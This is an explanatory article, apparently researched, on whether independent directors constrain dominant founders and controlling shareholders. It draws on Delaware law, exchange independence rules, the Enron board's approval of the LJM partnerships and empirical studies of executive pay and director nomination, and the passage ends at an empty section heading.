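# Whether independent directors constrain dominant founders and controlling shareholders

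## Independent directors, controlling shareholders and how a check is measured

An independent director is a board member with no significant ties to the company's managers or, under some rules, to its controlling shareholder. Legislators, stock exchanges and courts in many countries rely on independent directors to supervise chief executives and to protect investors from owners powerful enough to enrich themselves at other shareholders' expense. Lawyers and economists disagree about how well these directors do either job at a company that one person dominates. The answer depends largely on how directors gain and lose their seats, and on what counts as evidence that a board has constrained anyone.

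### The board and its electors

A board sits between the shareholders and the executives. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and section 141 of the Delaware Code puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board. The directors hire, pay and dismiss the chief executive, approve budgets and large transactions, and oversee the accounts, often through committees. They normally act by majority vote, so a lone director who objects to a decision usually cannot block it.

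Shareholders elect the directors, normally at an annual meeting. Under sections 211 to 216 of the Delaware Code, each share carries one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise. That exception is the legal basis for dual-class shares, some of which carry more votes than others. The default rule is plurality voting, in which the candidates with the most votes win, so a nominee can win with a single vote if there are only as many candidates as seats. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (Hamdani and Kastiel, 2023) reports that most large companies have moved to majority voting. Under that rule, a nominee needs more than half the votes, so shareholders can reject a nominee even when there is no rival candidate.

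Holders of a majority of the votes can also remove a director in mid-term, with or without cause. The main exception is a classified board, whose seats fall into two or three groups with terms ending in different years. Shareholders normally need cause to remove a director from such a board. The share of S&P 500 companies with classified boards fell from 60% in 2000 to 11% in 2020. Directors cannot remove a fellow director, a rule that the Delaware Court of Chancery repeated in 2010, according to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*. A chief executive without a majority of the votes therefore cannot sack a troublesome director, but a controlling shareholder can. The controlling shareholder rarely needs to, because it is enough not to nominate the director again, as Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017) point out in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*.

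### What the tests of independence cover

The New York Stock Exchange's *Listed Company Manual* has a general test of independence and a set of fixed bars. Under the general test, the board must determine that a director has "no material relationship" with the company. The fixed bars exclude some people regardless of the board's view. A director is not independent if, in the last three years, he or she worked for the company or a close relative was one of its executive officers. The same applies if the director or a close relative received more than $120,000 from the company, beyond directors' fees and pension, in any twelve months of that period. A director is also not independent if payments between the company and his or her employer exceed $1 million or 2% of the employer's revenue, whichever is greater. Further bars cover ties to the company's auditors and executives who sit on each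 other's pay committees.

These bars cover jobs and money but not friendship, gratitude or admiration. They mainly concern ties to the company because, as the manual puts it, "the concern is independence from management", so even a very large shareholding does not by itself disqualify anyone. It also doesn't matter who proposed the director, so a controlling shareholder's old friend, picked for the seat by that shareholder, can clear every fixed bar.

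Delaware judges have sometimes looked beyond the exchange tests. Bebchuk and Hamdani cite one case in which the court doubted the independence of a director who owned a private plane with the controller, and another decided partly because of a friendship of more than fifty years. But in 2025 the state's legislature gave those tests more weight. Under section 144 of the Delaware Code, if the board of a listed company finds that a director meets the exchange's criteria, courts presume that the director is disinterested in a deal to which the director is not a party. Where a controller is involved, the board must also apply the criteria to the director's ties with the controller, which closes one gap in the exchange's test. The legislature deliberately left the other gap open, so nomination by someone with a stake in the deal is not by itself evidence against the director.

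Giovanni Strampelli, a law professor at Bocconi University, distinguishes independence in appearance from independence in mind. In *How to Enhance Directors' Independence at Controlled Companies*, he argues that formal tests assess only appearance, and that long tenure, social ties and groupthink can weaken independence of mind even in a director who passes those tests.

### Three settings

What a director is supposed to be independent of varies with who holds power.

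Where ownership is dispersed, no shareholder has enough votes to choose the board, and the chief executive holds the most power. Managers may run the company for their own benefit, overpaying themselves or staying in office after poor results. Directors supervise them on behalf of shareholders, who are too scattered to do it themselves. In principle, elections help because shareholders can vote against a director who neglects them.

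Independent directors have a different job when one shareholder holds a majority of the votes. Bebchuk and Hamdani counted 379 companies in the Russell 3000 index of American shares that had a shareholder with more than 30% of the voting shares at the end of 2016. In 220 of them, that shareholder had more than half. Such owners are even more common in Europe, Asia and Latin America. A large owner has both the money at stake and the votes to discipline managers, so there is less risk that managers go unchecked. But there is more risk of tunnelling, the transfer of a company's value to its controller. The company might buy assets from the controller's private firm at too high a price, sell the controller new shares too cheaply, or overpay the controller's relatives. Directors now have to protect the public shareholders, meaning everyone except the controller, in decisions where their interests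 differ from the controller's.

Election supported directors in their first task but works against them in this one, because the controlling shareholder they are meant to restrain is also the voter they must please. Bebchuk and Hamdani conclude that such directors have reasons to side with the controller and too few to resist. But they also write that professional pride and legal duty count for something, and they cite studies of reforms in South Korea, Taiwan, India and China which suggest that independent directors at controlled firms can raise share value.

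The hardest case is a founder or chief executive who dominates without a majority of the votes. Hamdani and Kastiel call such people "superstar CEOs" and attribute their power to a shared belief among directors and investors that no one else can deliver the company's returns. A CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Superstar CEOs and the Limits of Fiduciary Law* (2025), names Elon Musk, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI as examples. Suppose investors think that a chief executive adds $20 billion of value that no successor could. A board that cares only about shareholders may then rationally tolerate $5 billion of harm rather than risk a resignation. These directors have not been captured and may have no ties to the chief executive, but they defer because they share the investors' belief.

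A remedy for one setting may therefore fail in another. Letting public shareholders choose some directors would weaken a majority owner's hold over them. It would do much less to constrain a superstar, because public shareholders often believe in the leader too. Even WeWork's experienced investors allowed the company to do business with its own chief executive. Hamdani and Kastiel see limits to a superstar's power. It should fade when markets lose faith in the leader, and boards should step in once the expected harm exceeds the leader's special contribution. These limits protect shareholders more than outsiders, whose losses count only if they also reduce the company's value.

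Scholars disagree about whether courts should treat such a leader as a controller. Hamdani and Kastiel doubt that judges could reliably tell a superstar from a chief executive who is merely good. In *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025), Aggarwal and Eldar propose that courts look harder at any board decision made under "disproportionate influence". One of their reasons is that Delaware's new definition of control generally requires at least a third of the votes, which leaves out many founders.

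### How 10% of the shares can carry most of the votes

According to Hamdani and Kastiel, founders whom investors regard as critical also bargain for extra votes when the company goes public. Almost 30% of American flotations between 2017 and 2019 had dual-class shares, as did 46.6% of technology flotations in 2021.

In a company with 1,000 shares, the founder might hold 100 shares with ten votes each, and the public 900 with one vote each.

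| Holder | Shares | Share of equity | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 100 | 10% | 1,000 | 52.6% |
| Public | 900 | 90% | 900 | 47.4% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% | 1,900 | 100% |

A founder who owns a fraction *e* of the shares, each carrying *v* votes while every other share carries one, has a majority of the votes when *v* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. For a founder with 10% of the equity, the threshold is nine, so ten votes a share are enough. At ten votes a share, the founder could sell down to just over 9.1% of the equity and keep control.

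If the board has nine seats and each share's votes count separately for each seat, the founder fills all nine, even though the public has 47.4% of the votes. Delaware law lets a company's charter adopt cumulative voting instead, which allows shareholders to cast all their votes for a few candidates. The public could then be sure of four seats, but the founder would still have five.

The gap between votes and equity also makes tunnelling more profitable for the founder. If the company overpays by $100 million for a business that the founder owns outright, the founder gains $100 million as seller and loses $10 million as a 10% shareholder, a net gain of $90 million at the public shareholders' expense. With one vote per share, the founder would need 52.6% of the equity to hold the same voting power, and would net only $47.4 million from the same deal. Bebchuk and Hamdani cite a substantial body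 of evidence that the risk of such diversion rises as the gap between votes and equity widens.

### Constraining and ratifying

A board constrains a leader when an observer in the room could record the board refusing, changing or delaying a proposal, forcing the leader to disclose information they would have kept back, or removing the leader. A board ratifies when it approves what the leader proposes and does none of these things. Neither term means that the decision was good or bad, since boards sometimes ratify good ideas and sometimes block them.

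The number of "no" votes is by itself a poor measure of constraint, because a strong board and a weak one can both approve every proposal unanimously. A chief executive who faces a strong board may drop or rewrite, after a few telephone calls, any proposal that might not pass, while a weak board approves whatever it receives. Distinguishing between them requires the earlier drafts, the withdrawn proposals and the questions that directors asked before the vote, which companies almost never publish.

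Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) got an unusually close view of board discussions in *What do Boards Really Do?* by obtaining the full minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake, nine of them wholly state-owned. The minutes covered one year per company between 2007 and 2009. They recorded what each person said at 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, and ran to 4,758 pages. Schwartz-Ziv coded every item by hand for whether the board followed the chief executive's proposal, and whether the directors split, asked for more information or reshaped the plan.

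Boards rarely voted against the chief executive. They did so, wholly or partly, in 2.5% of decisions and in only 1% of those on business matters. Votes were not unanimous in 3.3% of cases. (The paper's abstract gives 3.3% as the rate of disagreement with the chief executive, apparently by mistake.) In 99% of cases the directors were given only one option. Some decisions had already been made by the time they reached the board. One chief executive chose a new strategic partner and told the board afterwards, leaving it only the legal papers to approve.

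The boards look less passive on the other measures. They asked for further information or an update on 8% of issues, with company averages from 1% to 21%, and took some initiative on 8.1%, from small amendments to a new policy. In 63% of meetings, the directors did at least one of these things or departed from the chief executive's proposal. However, one such issue was enough for a meeting to count, and the rate across all issues was 19.2%. A request for information is also a weak form of constraint, and the minutes often do not show whether the directors got what they asked for.

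Two budget disputes in the minutes support the warning about votes. In both companies the directors wanted deep cuts. One board told its chief executive to write a new budget. The other chief executive replied that such interference came close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved the original budget. The second company's voting record shows only agreement, although its directors had objected before giving way. Public records can also hide cases where the board prevailed. Four of the eleven companies had replaced their chief executive or were doing so, and at least two of those departures may have looked voluntary although the board had forced them.

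These numbers may not hold for other boards. The sample is small, and ministers appointed the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect better-paid directors elsewhere to be more active, and they had no record of conversations outside the boardroom. The numbers are also limited as evidence about dominant founders, because the controlling owner here was the state and the manager was a hired employee with no seat on the board. Since directors so seldom voted against a manager they could dismiss, they seem unlikely to vote "no" more often against somebody who can dismiss them, but the study did not test that.

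### Telling cause from coincidence

Most researchers never see board minutes, so they compare the makeup of boards with results such as profits or share prices. The main problem is reverse causation. If controlled companies with more independent directors are worth more, the directors may have prevented tunnelling, or honest controllers who never meant to tunnel may have invited independent directors to advertise the fact. The bias can also run the other way. When a company adds independent directors after a scandal, they will look harmful because their appointment coincides with the bad news.

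Researchers can avoid this problem with a natural experiment, in which something other than a company's own choice determines whether it has independent directors. For example, a new law might require them only at companies above a certain size. Firms just above and just below the threshold should be similar, so researchers can compare how the two groups change. If the covered firms gain 8% in value and the others 3%, the estimated effect is five percentage points. The estimate is unreliable if other rules start at the same threshold or if firms shrink to stay below it, and it may not hold for companies far from the threshold.

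An event study uses share prices to estimate how investors reacted to an announcement. Researchers estimate how much a share would normally have moved given the market's movement that day, then subtract this from its actual movement to get the abnormal return. If a share normally rises 1.2% when the market rises 1%, but rises 3.2% on the day of the announcement, when the market also rises 1%, its abnormal return is 2%. A single share could move that much by chance, so researchers average over many companies. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of other news that day if a law affects every company at once, because the other news can affect them all too. And if investors expected the law, prices will already have moved before the announcement.

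An event study measures investors' expectations, at the time of the event, of how much value the directors will add. A share price can rise because investors expect directors to refuse bad deals, because they expect controllers to stop proposing them, or because they see the reform as a sign of stricter enforcement to come. The abnormal return alone can't show which of these reasons explains the rise.

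## The American rules after Enron and what they changed

When Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, it was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States, and its board looked respectable on paper. No shareholder controlled the company. *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011) cites a count in which eleven of Enron's fourteen directors were independent. A former dean of Stanford's business school had chaired the audit committee for more than ten years. Congress and the stock exchanges responded by requiring other companies' boards to have much the same formal features as Enron's.

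### What Enron's directors approved

Much of what outsiders know about Enron's board comes from *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The subcommittee's staff interviewed 13 current and former directors and read the available minutes. The report's clearest example of the board's conduct is its handling of a series of private partnerships called LJM.

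In June 1999 Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, proposed to run the first of these partnerships, which would do business with Enron. The company's code of conduct barred employees from profiting from such a firm unless the chief executive found that the arrangement would not harm Enron. Kenneth Lay, the chairman and chief executive, granted the waiver and asked the board to ratify it, although company rules did not require a board vote. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, may have suggested the vote. One Andersen accountant had written "Conflicts galore" about the plan in an internal email. The partner in charge of the Enron audit agreed that the plan was a bad idea, but replied that Andersen would accept it only with the board's approval. The directors' vote therefore seems to have helped the plan past a sceptical auditor, even though Lay had already granted the waiver.

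The directors received the proposal by fax three days before a telephone meeting on 28 June, and the finance committee had not reviewed it. The partnership's first deal was to insure Enron's $300 million holding in a technology company against a fall in price, at no cost to Enron, and to pay Enron $50 million as well. The meeting lasted an hour and also dealt with a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. The board approved the waiver. It approved a second partnership that October, after a 90-minute committee meeting, and a third a year later with even less debate. Fastow was so sure of the second vote that the bank Merrill Lynch released the offering document to investors the day after it was held.

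Directors told the subcommittee that they had relied on controls to keep the deals fair. The audit committee reviewed the deals once a year, for 15 to 30 minutes. At its first review it had a single sheet of paper that described eight transactions in ten words or fewer each. None of its members ever asked for the approval forms, which were typically a few pages long. Many directors assumed that Enron's president, Jeffrey Skilling, was checking the deals and Fastow's earnings from them, but Skilling later testified that approving the deals was not part of his job. In May 2000 managers told the finance committee that the second partnership expected a return of about 18%. Five months later LJM claimed 69% in a report to its own investors, and no Enron director asked to see that report. The partnerships made hundreds of millions of dollars at Enron's expense.

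Enron's directors could recall only two occasions in many years when anyone had voted against a proposal. That alone proves little, because dissent was also rare on the Israeli boards that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied. The directors' failure to ask questions is better evidence that the board merely approved what was put to it. They had the power to demand the approval forms and the investor report, and either would have shown them that something was wrong.

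Enron's managers did keep some things from the outside directors. In August 2001 an employee, Sherron Watkins, warned Lay in a letter that Enron might collapse in accounting scandals. In October the outside directors heard only that an anonymous employee had raised concerns and that the company's lawyers saw nothing worth pursuing. Most of them learned from the press that Enron was cutting its stated equity by $1.2 billion. The Senate subcommittee accepted that managers had sometimes misled the board, but concluded that the directors had known enough to act. Its staff were investigating after the bankruptcy, when warning signs were easier to see. However, the audit committee had heard in February 1999 that Enron's accounting was "at the edge" of acceptable practice. Some of the outside directors later paid investors with their own money.

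### The rules of 2002 and 2003

The subcommittee blamed the board's passivity partly on money. Most of the outside directors had financial ties to Enron beyond their board pay, which was about $350,000 a year, more than twice the average at large American companies. The board also did not regularly meet without managers present. Regulation seemed able to fix both problems.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, the same month the subcommittee published its findings. For boards, the act mainly requires that every member of the audit committee be independent and that the committee, not management, hire, pay and supervise the outside auditor. Members may not accept consulting or advisory fees from the company, however small. They also may not be "affiliated persons", a category that can include a controlling shareholder and the controller's executives. This ban is one of the few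 American rules that cover a director's ties to a controller as well as to management.

The act also bans most company loans to executives and bars auditors from doing internal audits for companies whose accounts they audit. Both bans responded to practices at Enron. Lay had drawn more than $77 million in cash from a company credit line in one year and repaid it in Enron shares. Andersen audited Enron's accounts and also did internal audits for the company. Enron paid it about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting.

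New standards at the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq, which the SEC (2003), the federal securities regulator, approved on 4 November 2003, extended the principle from one committee to the whole board. They tightened the definition of independence and required a majority of directors to meet it. At New York-listed companies, the committees that nominated directors and set executives' pay had to consist solely of independent directors, according to an exchange statement carried by Mondo Visione. Nasdaq companies could use such committees or have a majority of their independent directors do those jobs. Independent directors also had to meet regularly on their own, according to FindLaw's *SEC Approves Final NYSE and Nasdaq Corporate Governance Standards*. Most companies had to comply by their first annual meeting after 15 January 2004. Companies with a majority owner could claim an exemption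 from much of this, but not from the audit committee rule.

The new tests would have caught some of the ties on Enron's board and missed others. John Urquhart received $493,914 from Enron for consulting in 2000, far above the exchange's limit. Lord Wakeham received $72,000, which was under the limit. That fee would have barred him from the audit committee but not from counting as an independent director. Herbert Winokur sat on the board of a firm that sold oilfield equipment to Enron, but the bar on business dealings covers a supplier's employees, not its outside directors. Two directors had served as president of a Texas cancer centre to which Enron and Lay gave nearly $600,000 in five years. As Tung points out, donations do not disqualify a director. The company has to disclose them only if they exceed the greater of $1 million or 2% of the charity's revenue in a year. Enron's board would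 still have had to declare each of these relationships immaterial, but it would have been judging its own members.

The meetings without management would have changed the board's routine more. But Enron's audit committee had regularly offered Andersen the chance to speak without managers present, and Andersen had not shared its doubts.

### Chief executives' pay

Before the new rules, researchers had looked for a link between independent boards and company performance and found none. Tung cites a 2002 study and two later literature reviews that agree. The lack of a link could mean that independence has no effect, or that reverse causation hides the effect. For example, a successful chief executive may win the freedom to appoint friends, which would make independent directors look less useful than they are.

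Wintoki, Linck and Netter (2012) tried to remove this bias in *Endogeneity and the Dynamics of Internal Corporate Governance*. They followed about 6,000 American companies from 1991 to 2003. They studied changes within each company and used its board and results from earlier years to predict its current board. This year's surprises cannot have influenced those earlier figures, so any remaining link should run from the board to performance. They found no causal effect of board structure on current performance. But old data can predict later board changes poorly, so the method could miss a modest effect. The period also ended before the exchanges' rules took hold.

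The rules offered a cleaner test because they forced some companies to change their boards while others already complied. Chhaochharia and Grinstein (2009) used this natural experiment to study chief executives' pay. Pay at the companies that had to change fell by about 17% relative to pay at the others, as expected if independent directors restrain chief executives.

Guthrie, Sokolowsky and Wan (2010), in *CEO Compensation and Board Structure Revisited*, repeated the analysis with the same data on 865 companies over six years. They found that two companies accounted for most of the result. At Apple, Steve Jobs's total pay fell from $600 million in 2000, nearly all of it in share options that later proved worthless, to $1 a year in 2004 and 2005. At Fossil, a watchmaker, chief executive Kosta Kartsotis asked for his pay to be cut from $255,000 to almost nothing. Without these two companies,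 which supplied 12 of the 5,190 yearly observations, the estimate shrinks by 74%, to a little over 4%, and is no longer statistically significant.

Two companies can have this much influence because studies of pay usually use logarithms, which treat every halving as the same size. On that scale, a fall from $600 million to $1 counts as about 29 halvings, while a 17% cut counts as roughly a quarter of one.

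The two outliers also show why pay is a poor measure of a board's strength when a founder or large owner runs the company. Kartsotis and his brother, Fossil's founder and chairman, together owned about 30% of its shares. Jobs's Apple shares gained $465 million between 2003 and 2005. People with such large holdings can easily give up a salary, so a researcher who looks only at pay may credit the directors with restraint that the leader chose.

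In the same data, however, chief executives' pay rose at companies that had to make their pay committees fully independent, compared with those that already complied. In their published version, Guthrie and colleagues report that this happened particularly where shareholders were already monitoring management well, which is hard to explain as managers exploiting a weak board. The new committees may have thought that higher pay was worth it, or may have copied what other companies paid, as Enron's pay committee did. Either way, the study does not support the idea that requiring independence holds pay down.

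### Cheap and costly information

Enron's directors relied on a few executives for their information. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, asked whether that dependence determines how useful outside directors are. They compared companies whose audit committees did not meet the coming rules in 2000 with companies that already complied, and tracked both groups up to 2005.

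They then used stock-market analysts' forecasts to rank companies by how hard it is for outsiders to learn about them. A company ranked as easier to learn about if more analysts followed it, their profit forecasts agreed more closely and those forecasts were more accurate.

Across all companies, adding independent directors made no measurable difference on average, but that average combined two opposite effects. The table gives the estimates Tung reports for a 10% increase in the percentage of independent directors. Tobin's Q is the market value of a company's assets divided by what it would cost to replace them.

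| Cost of information | Return on assets | Tobin's Q | Annual share return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of companies | 1.3% higher | 8.1% higher | 3.8% higher |
| Highest quarter of companies | 1.7% lower | 15.8% lower | 2.4% lower |

One explanation is that managers at easily understood companies had been keeping outsiders off the board to avoid supervision, so the rules benefited their shareholders. At companies that are hard to understand, a new outside director may replace someone who knew the business and could advise and supervise better. Special expertise did not seem to help, since directors' financial knowledge, academic posts and jobs at other companies had no significant effect on performance.

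Before the rules took effect, companies seem to have only slightly considered how hard it was to obtain information when choosing their boards. The share of independent directors was just 2.7% lower at the companies where information was hardest to obtain than at those where it was easiest.

Effects this large are somewhat suspect, because it seems unlikely that one or two new directors could lower a company's Tobin's Q by almost 16%. Other parts of Sarbanes-Oxley, such as its rules on internal controls, took effect in the same years and may have cost the non-complying companies more than the others. Duchin and colleagues controlled for differences in size and industry, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it.

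Tung raises two doubts about the index. Directors can see internal documents that analysts cannot, so a company that baffles analysts may be clear enough to its board. Managers also influence forecasts through the guidance they give. The index might have rated Enron as easy to understand even while it was hiding billions of dollars of liabilities, because its managers worked to smooth its reported earnings, and smooth earnings are easy to forecast.

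The result is also an average over American listed companies, most of which have no majority owner. It does not distinguish between directors who lack information because the business is complicated and those who lack it because a controller withholds it, which can happen even at a simple business.

### Friends and sudden deaths

Independence may also have a weak average effect because the legal tests let through too many directors who are not independent in practice. Hwang and Kim (2009), whose study Tung describes, examined the boards of Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005. They counted a director as socially dependent if the director shared at least two of five things with the chief executive: a university attended at about the same time, military service, region of birth, academic discipline and industry.

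Boards with a majority of legally independent directors paid chief executives no less than other boards did. Pay was $3.3 million lower, against an average of $12.8 million, where most directors were both legally and socially independent. Chief executives with socially dependent boards were less likely to lose their jobs, and their pay fell less when the share price dropped.

The extra pay that went with social ties also went with worse operating results afterwards, which counts against the idea that a friendly board might be worth having if a complicated company needs advice more than supervision. The study is weaker evidence than a natural experiment, because nobody forced these companies to change their boards. Tung adds that it omits other known influences on pay, such as whether the chief executive took office before the head of the pay committee joined the board. It also covers only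 the very largest companies, few of which have a controlling shareholder.

If investors think an independent director is protecting their money, the share price should fall when that director dies suddenly, an event companies cannot plan. Nguyen and Nielsen (2010) tested this in *The value of independent directors*, using American cases from 1994 to 2007. Of 229 directors who died suddenly, 108 were independent, according to a summary by HKUST (2011), a university in Hong Kong. The share price fell by an average of 0.85% after an independent director's death, or about $35 million at a company of average size in the sample.

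A share might move 3% for unrelated reasons, but the average of 108 such movements would typically be only about 0.3% away from zero. In an earlier draft with a slightly larger sample, Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen (2008) found no significant share-price reaction to the deaths of executives on the board or of outsiders with business ties to the company. Nguyen and Nielsen also controlled for directors' individual qualities, to separate independence from talent, and found that independence still had value.

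The studies of sudden deaths address a different question from those that found no average effect. The directors who died had been chosen by companies that mostly wanted them, whereas the rules of 2003 made reluctant companies find new ones. Sudden deaths therefore give little guidance on what an independent director would add at a company that appoints one only because it must. Fogel, Ma and Morck (2014), in *Powerful Independent Directors*, measured how well placed directors were in the network of business contacts. They found that share prices fell significantly after the sudden deaths of the best-connected independent directors, but not after those of the others. Boards with more of these well-connected directors also made fewer acquisitions that destroyed value and held chief executives more accountable. They suggest that good contacts give directors information that does not come from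 management, and enough standing to challenge a chief executive.

Later work has not settled whether forcing companies to appoint independent directors benefits shareholders. *Essays on the Value of CEOs and Directors* (2021), a thesis from Copenhagen Business School, still describes the direct evidence as "scant". Such evidence is even scarcer for companies with a controller, because the exemption spared many of them from the independent-majority rule. In a conference version of their paper, Nguyen and Nielsen (2009) found that share prices fell less after an independent director's death if the director had joined the board under the current chief executive. Investors apparently value a director's independence less if the person being supervised was already in charge when the director arrived, as is the case for every independent director at a company its founder has always controlled.

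## Who nominates the independent directors

One likely reason for this discount is that chief executives influence who joins their boards. The 2003 stock exchange rules took chief executives off the nominating committees of most large American companies, but a chief executive or controlling shareholder can still influence every other step in a director's selection.

### From the search to the vote

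When a board seat opens, the nominating committee decides what sort of person it wants, collects names and recommends one candidate to the full board. Almost all large American listed companies have such a committee, according to the Conference Board's *Board Practices and Composition* (2025). The committee's members must be independent, but anyone may suggest names to them.

Since 2003 the SEC has required companies to state who recommended each new independent director. *Searching for Directors* (Ferri, Ou and Wang, 2025) examined 20,746 directors who joined boards between 2010 and 2019 and found these statements for only 27%. Search firms had recommended 42% of that group, sitting independent directors 29%, and chief executives or other executives about 20%. The executives' true share is probably higher, because companies that disclosed only some of their sources were more likely to omit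 the source for directors who resembled a chief executive's typical choice, such as those with a direct connection to the chief executive.

About a quarter of the directors whom search firms recommended already had a direct connection to the board, and in 70% of those cases the connection was to the chief executive. Chief executives sometimes take part in the search openly. In 2011 Hewlett-Packard's nominating committee let the new chief executive, Léo Apotheker, join a temporary committee that looked for directors. It picked four people with professional ties to Apotheker, and investors criticised the board heavily. Coles, Daniel and Naveen point out in *Co-opted Boards* (2014) that chief executives at least approve the list of nominees, even when they suggest nobody.

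Shareholders then vote, usually on one candidate per seat. *Director Elections* (Kumar and McGowan, 2026) reports that nominees at Russell 3000 companies received 95.7% support on average between 1 January and 15 May 2026. Only 25 nominees got less than half the votes, and only the ten at companies that required a majority lost. A sitting director who loses may stay on while the board considers what to do. In 2026, some shareholders proposed requiring defeated directors to leave within nine months, but these proposals received 14.8% support on average, according to *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2026).

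After the first election, a director needs renomination to stay on the board, so the board can drop a troublesome member by leaving that person off the next list of nominees. S&P 500 companies appointed 364 new independent directors in the year to April 2026, only 7% of the total, and half the companies appointed none (Morrison, *S&P 500 Board Composition*, 2026). Departing directors had served for an average of 11.3 years (Spencer Stuart, *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot*, 2026). Where elections are annual, a director who stays that long needs about ten renominations.

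At a company with a controlling shareholder, the nominating committee knows that no candidate can win without the controller's votes, so it has little reason to propose anyone the controller would reject. Stock exchanges also exempt many controlled companies from having an independent nominating committee.

### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

In the 1990s chief executives could still sit on the committee that chose the directors who would supervise them. Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, used American data from 1994 to 1996 and counted a chief executive as involved if he or she sat on the nominating committee or if the company had no such committee. Companies with involved chief executives appointed fewer independent directors and more "gray" outsiders, who are not employees but have conflicts of interest. When these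 companies did appoint independent directors, their share prices reacted significantly less favorably than those of other companies.

The 2003 rules dealt with the gray outsiders by requiring an independent majority. They did less about the weaker share-price reaction, because investors were reacting to directors who already counted as independent. Companies whose chief executives were involved in choosing directors may have differed in other ways that made good candidates reluctant to join.

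Once chief executives were off the nominating committee, their influence over the choice of directors became harder to observe. Coles and colleagues used the timing of appointments as a proxy for it. They called a director "co-opted" if he or she joined the board after the chief executive took office, and measured co-option as the share of the board that was co-opted. Their data covered S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2010, with about 18,000 observations, each for one company in one year.

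On average, 69% of directors were independent and 47% were co-opted, meaning they had joined the board after the chief executive took office. Co-opted independent directors held 35% of all seats, and independent directors who had joined earlier held 34%. The independent share stayed at about 69% however long a chief executive served, but co-opted directors gradually replaced the earlier ones. A board can therefore look as independent in a chief executive's twelfth year as in the first, even if every director who took part in hiring the chief executive has left.

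Chief executives are normally more likely to lose their jobs after poor share returns. That link was almost two-thirds weaker where co-option, the share of directors appointed after the chief executive took office, was 32 percentage points (one standard deviation) above average. The same difference in co-option was associated with 7% higher pay for the chief executive, an increase of about $345,000 a year, and 3% more capital investment. The overall percentage of independent directors did little to explain dismissals or pay. The pattern was much the same for co-opted directors who were formally independent. Where independent directors from before the chief executive's time held more seats, dismissals followed performance more closely and pay was lower.

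A chief executive who performs well stays longer and so sees more directors arrive, which could explain some of these results. The results held when Coles and colleagues controlled for length of service and past returns. They also used the new exchange rules as a natural experiment. Companies without an independent majority had to recruit directors under their sitting chief executive, so a reform meant to strengthen boards raised co-option. In this test, the effect on pay remained clear, but the effect on dismissals was only weakly significant and the effect on investment was no longer significant. The dismissal figures are also rough, because the researchers counted any departure before the age of 60 as forced.

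When a director joined the board is an imperfect measure of the chief executive's influence, since some directors who joined after the chief executive owe that executive nothing. The measure is least useful at a company whose founder has always been in charge. Every other director there joined after the founder, so it cannot distinguish the founder's friends from outsiders whom investors insisted on.

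### Later posts from the controller

Tests of independence mostly concern a director's past and present ties, but a director may also hope to be rewarded with future ones. Da Lin, in *Beyond Beholden* (2019), looked for such rewards in freezeouts, deals in which a controlling shareholder buys out the public shareholders. The controller wants a low price, so the company usually forms a special committee of independent directors to negotiate. Lin collected 88 freezeouts of Delaware companies announced between 2000 and 2014, involving 77 controllers and 222 committee members. She then searched company filings and a database of directors for members who had been directors or senior executives at other companies under the same controller.

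She found such ties for 45 of the members (20.3%) and 28 of the controllers (36.4%). They were most common where one person controlled several listed companies and so had other board seats to offer. Of these 15 controllers, 13 had a tie with at least one committee member.

These figures include posts that directors held before the deal. A better estimate of possible rewards is the 25 of the 45 members who took a new post with the controller afterwards, or 11% of all the members studied. One of them was Paul Meister, who chaired the committee that negotiated with the investor Ronald Perelman over the company M&F Worldwide in 2011. Three months after the deal closed, Meister was invited to join the board of Scientific Games, in which Perelman held 34.2%. In 2014 he became president of Perelman's holding company. Another member of the committee joined the board of Revlon, which Perelman also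 controlled, within a year of the deal.

Lin's evidence shows that cooperative directors could reasonably hope for more work, but not that this hope affected how they negotiated. She studied only completed deals, so she could not compare these directors with others who had blocked an offer. She also did not test whether committees with such ties accepted lower prices. A controller may also rehire people because they are good at the job. However, public records miss many posts at private companies and other favours, so the true number of ties is probably higher.

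Some controllers choose directors who have a reason to protect other shareholders. Warren Buffett, for example, chose several of Berkshire Hathaway's directors from families with large holdings in the company. Evidence is mixed on whether the wider market for directors rewards those who protect shareholders. Lin cites a study which found that directors who rejected legal protections against takeovers later gained more board seats. She also cites research showing that directors of companies that had backdated share options, a way of disguising executives' pay, did no worse than others at finding new seats.

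### The case for involving the leader

There are reasonable arguments for letting a chief executive help choose directors. The chief executive knows what expertise the board lacks and may be able to persuade busy people to serve. A chief executive who expects directors to use bad news against them also has a reason to hide it, so a board of strangers may learn less than a board of allies. Duchin and colleagues found that extra outside directors did harm at companies that are hard to understand, which is consistent with this argument, but they did not examine who had chosen the directors.

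Ferri and colleagues tested the claim about expertise and found that directors whom executives had recommended had no more executive experience than those whom independent directors had recommended. They also had less board experience and smaller professional networks, and share prices reacted no better to their appointment. Of the directors recruited by search firms, 62% had held a top executive job at a listed company, compared with 35% to 38% of the other two groups.

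Loyalty explains the pattern better. Executives' recommendations were more common where the chief executive also chaired the board. Among recruits who already knew someone on the board, 84% of those recommended by executives knew the chief executive, compared with 49% of those recommended by independent directors. Shareholders later cast more votes against the executives' choices. However, the researchers saw only the candidates who got seats, and few companies had disclosed who recommended them. The researchers also could not observe whether chief executives speak more frankly to directors they helped to pick, so the argument about trust remains largely untested.

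### Boards that choose their own successors

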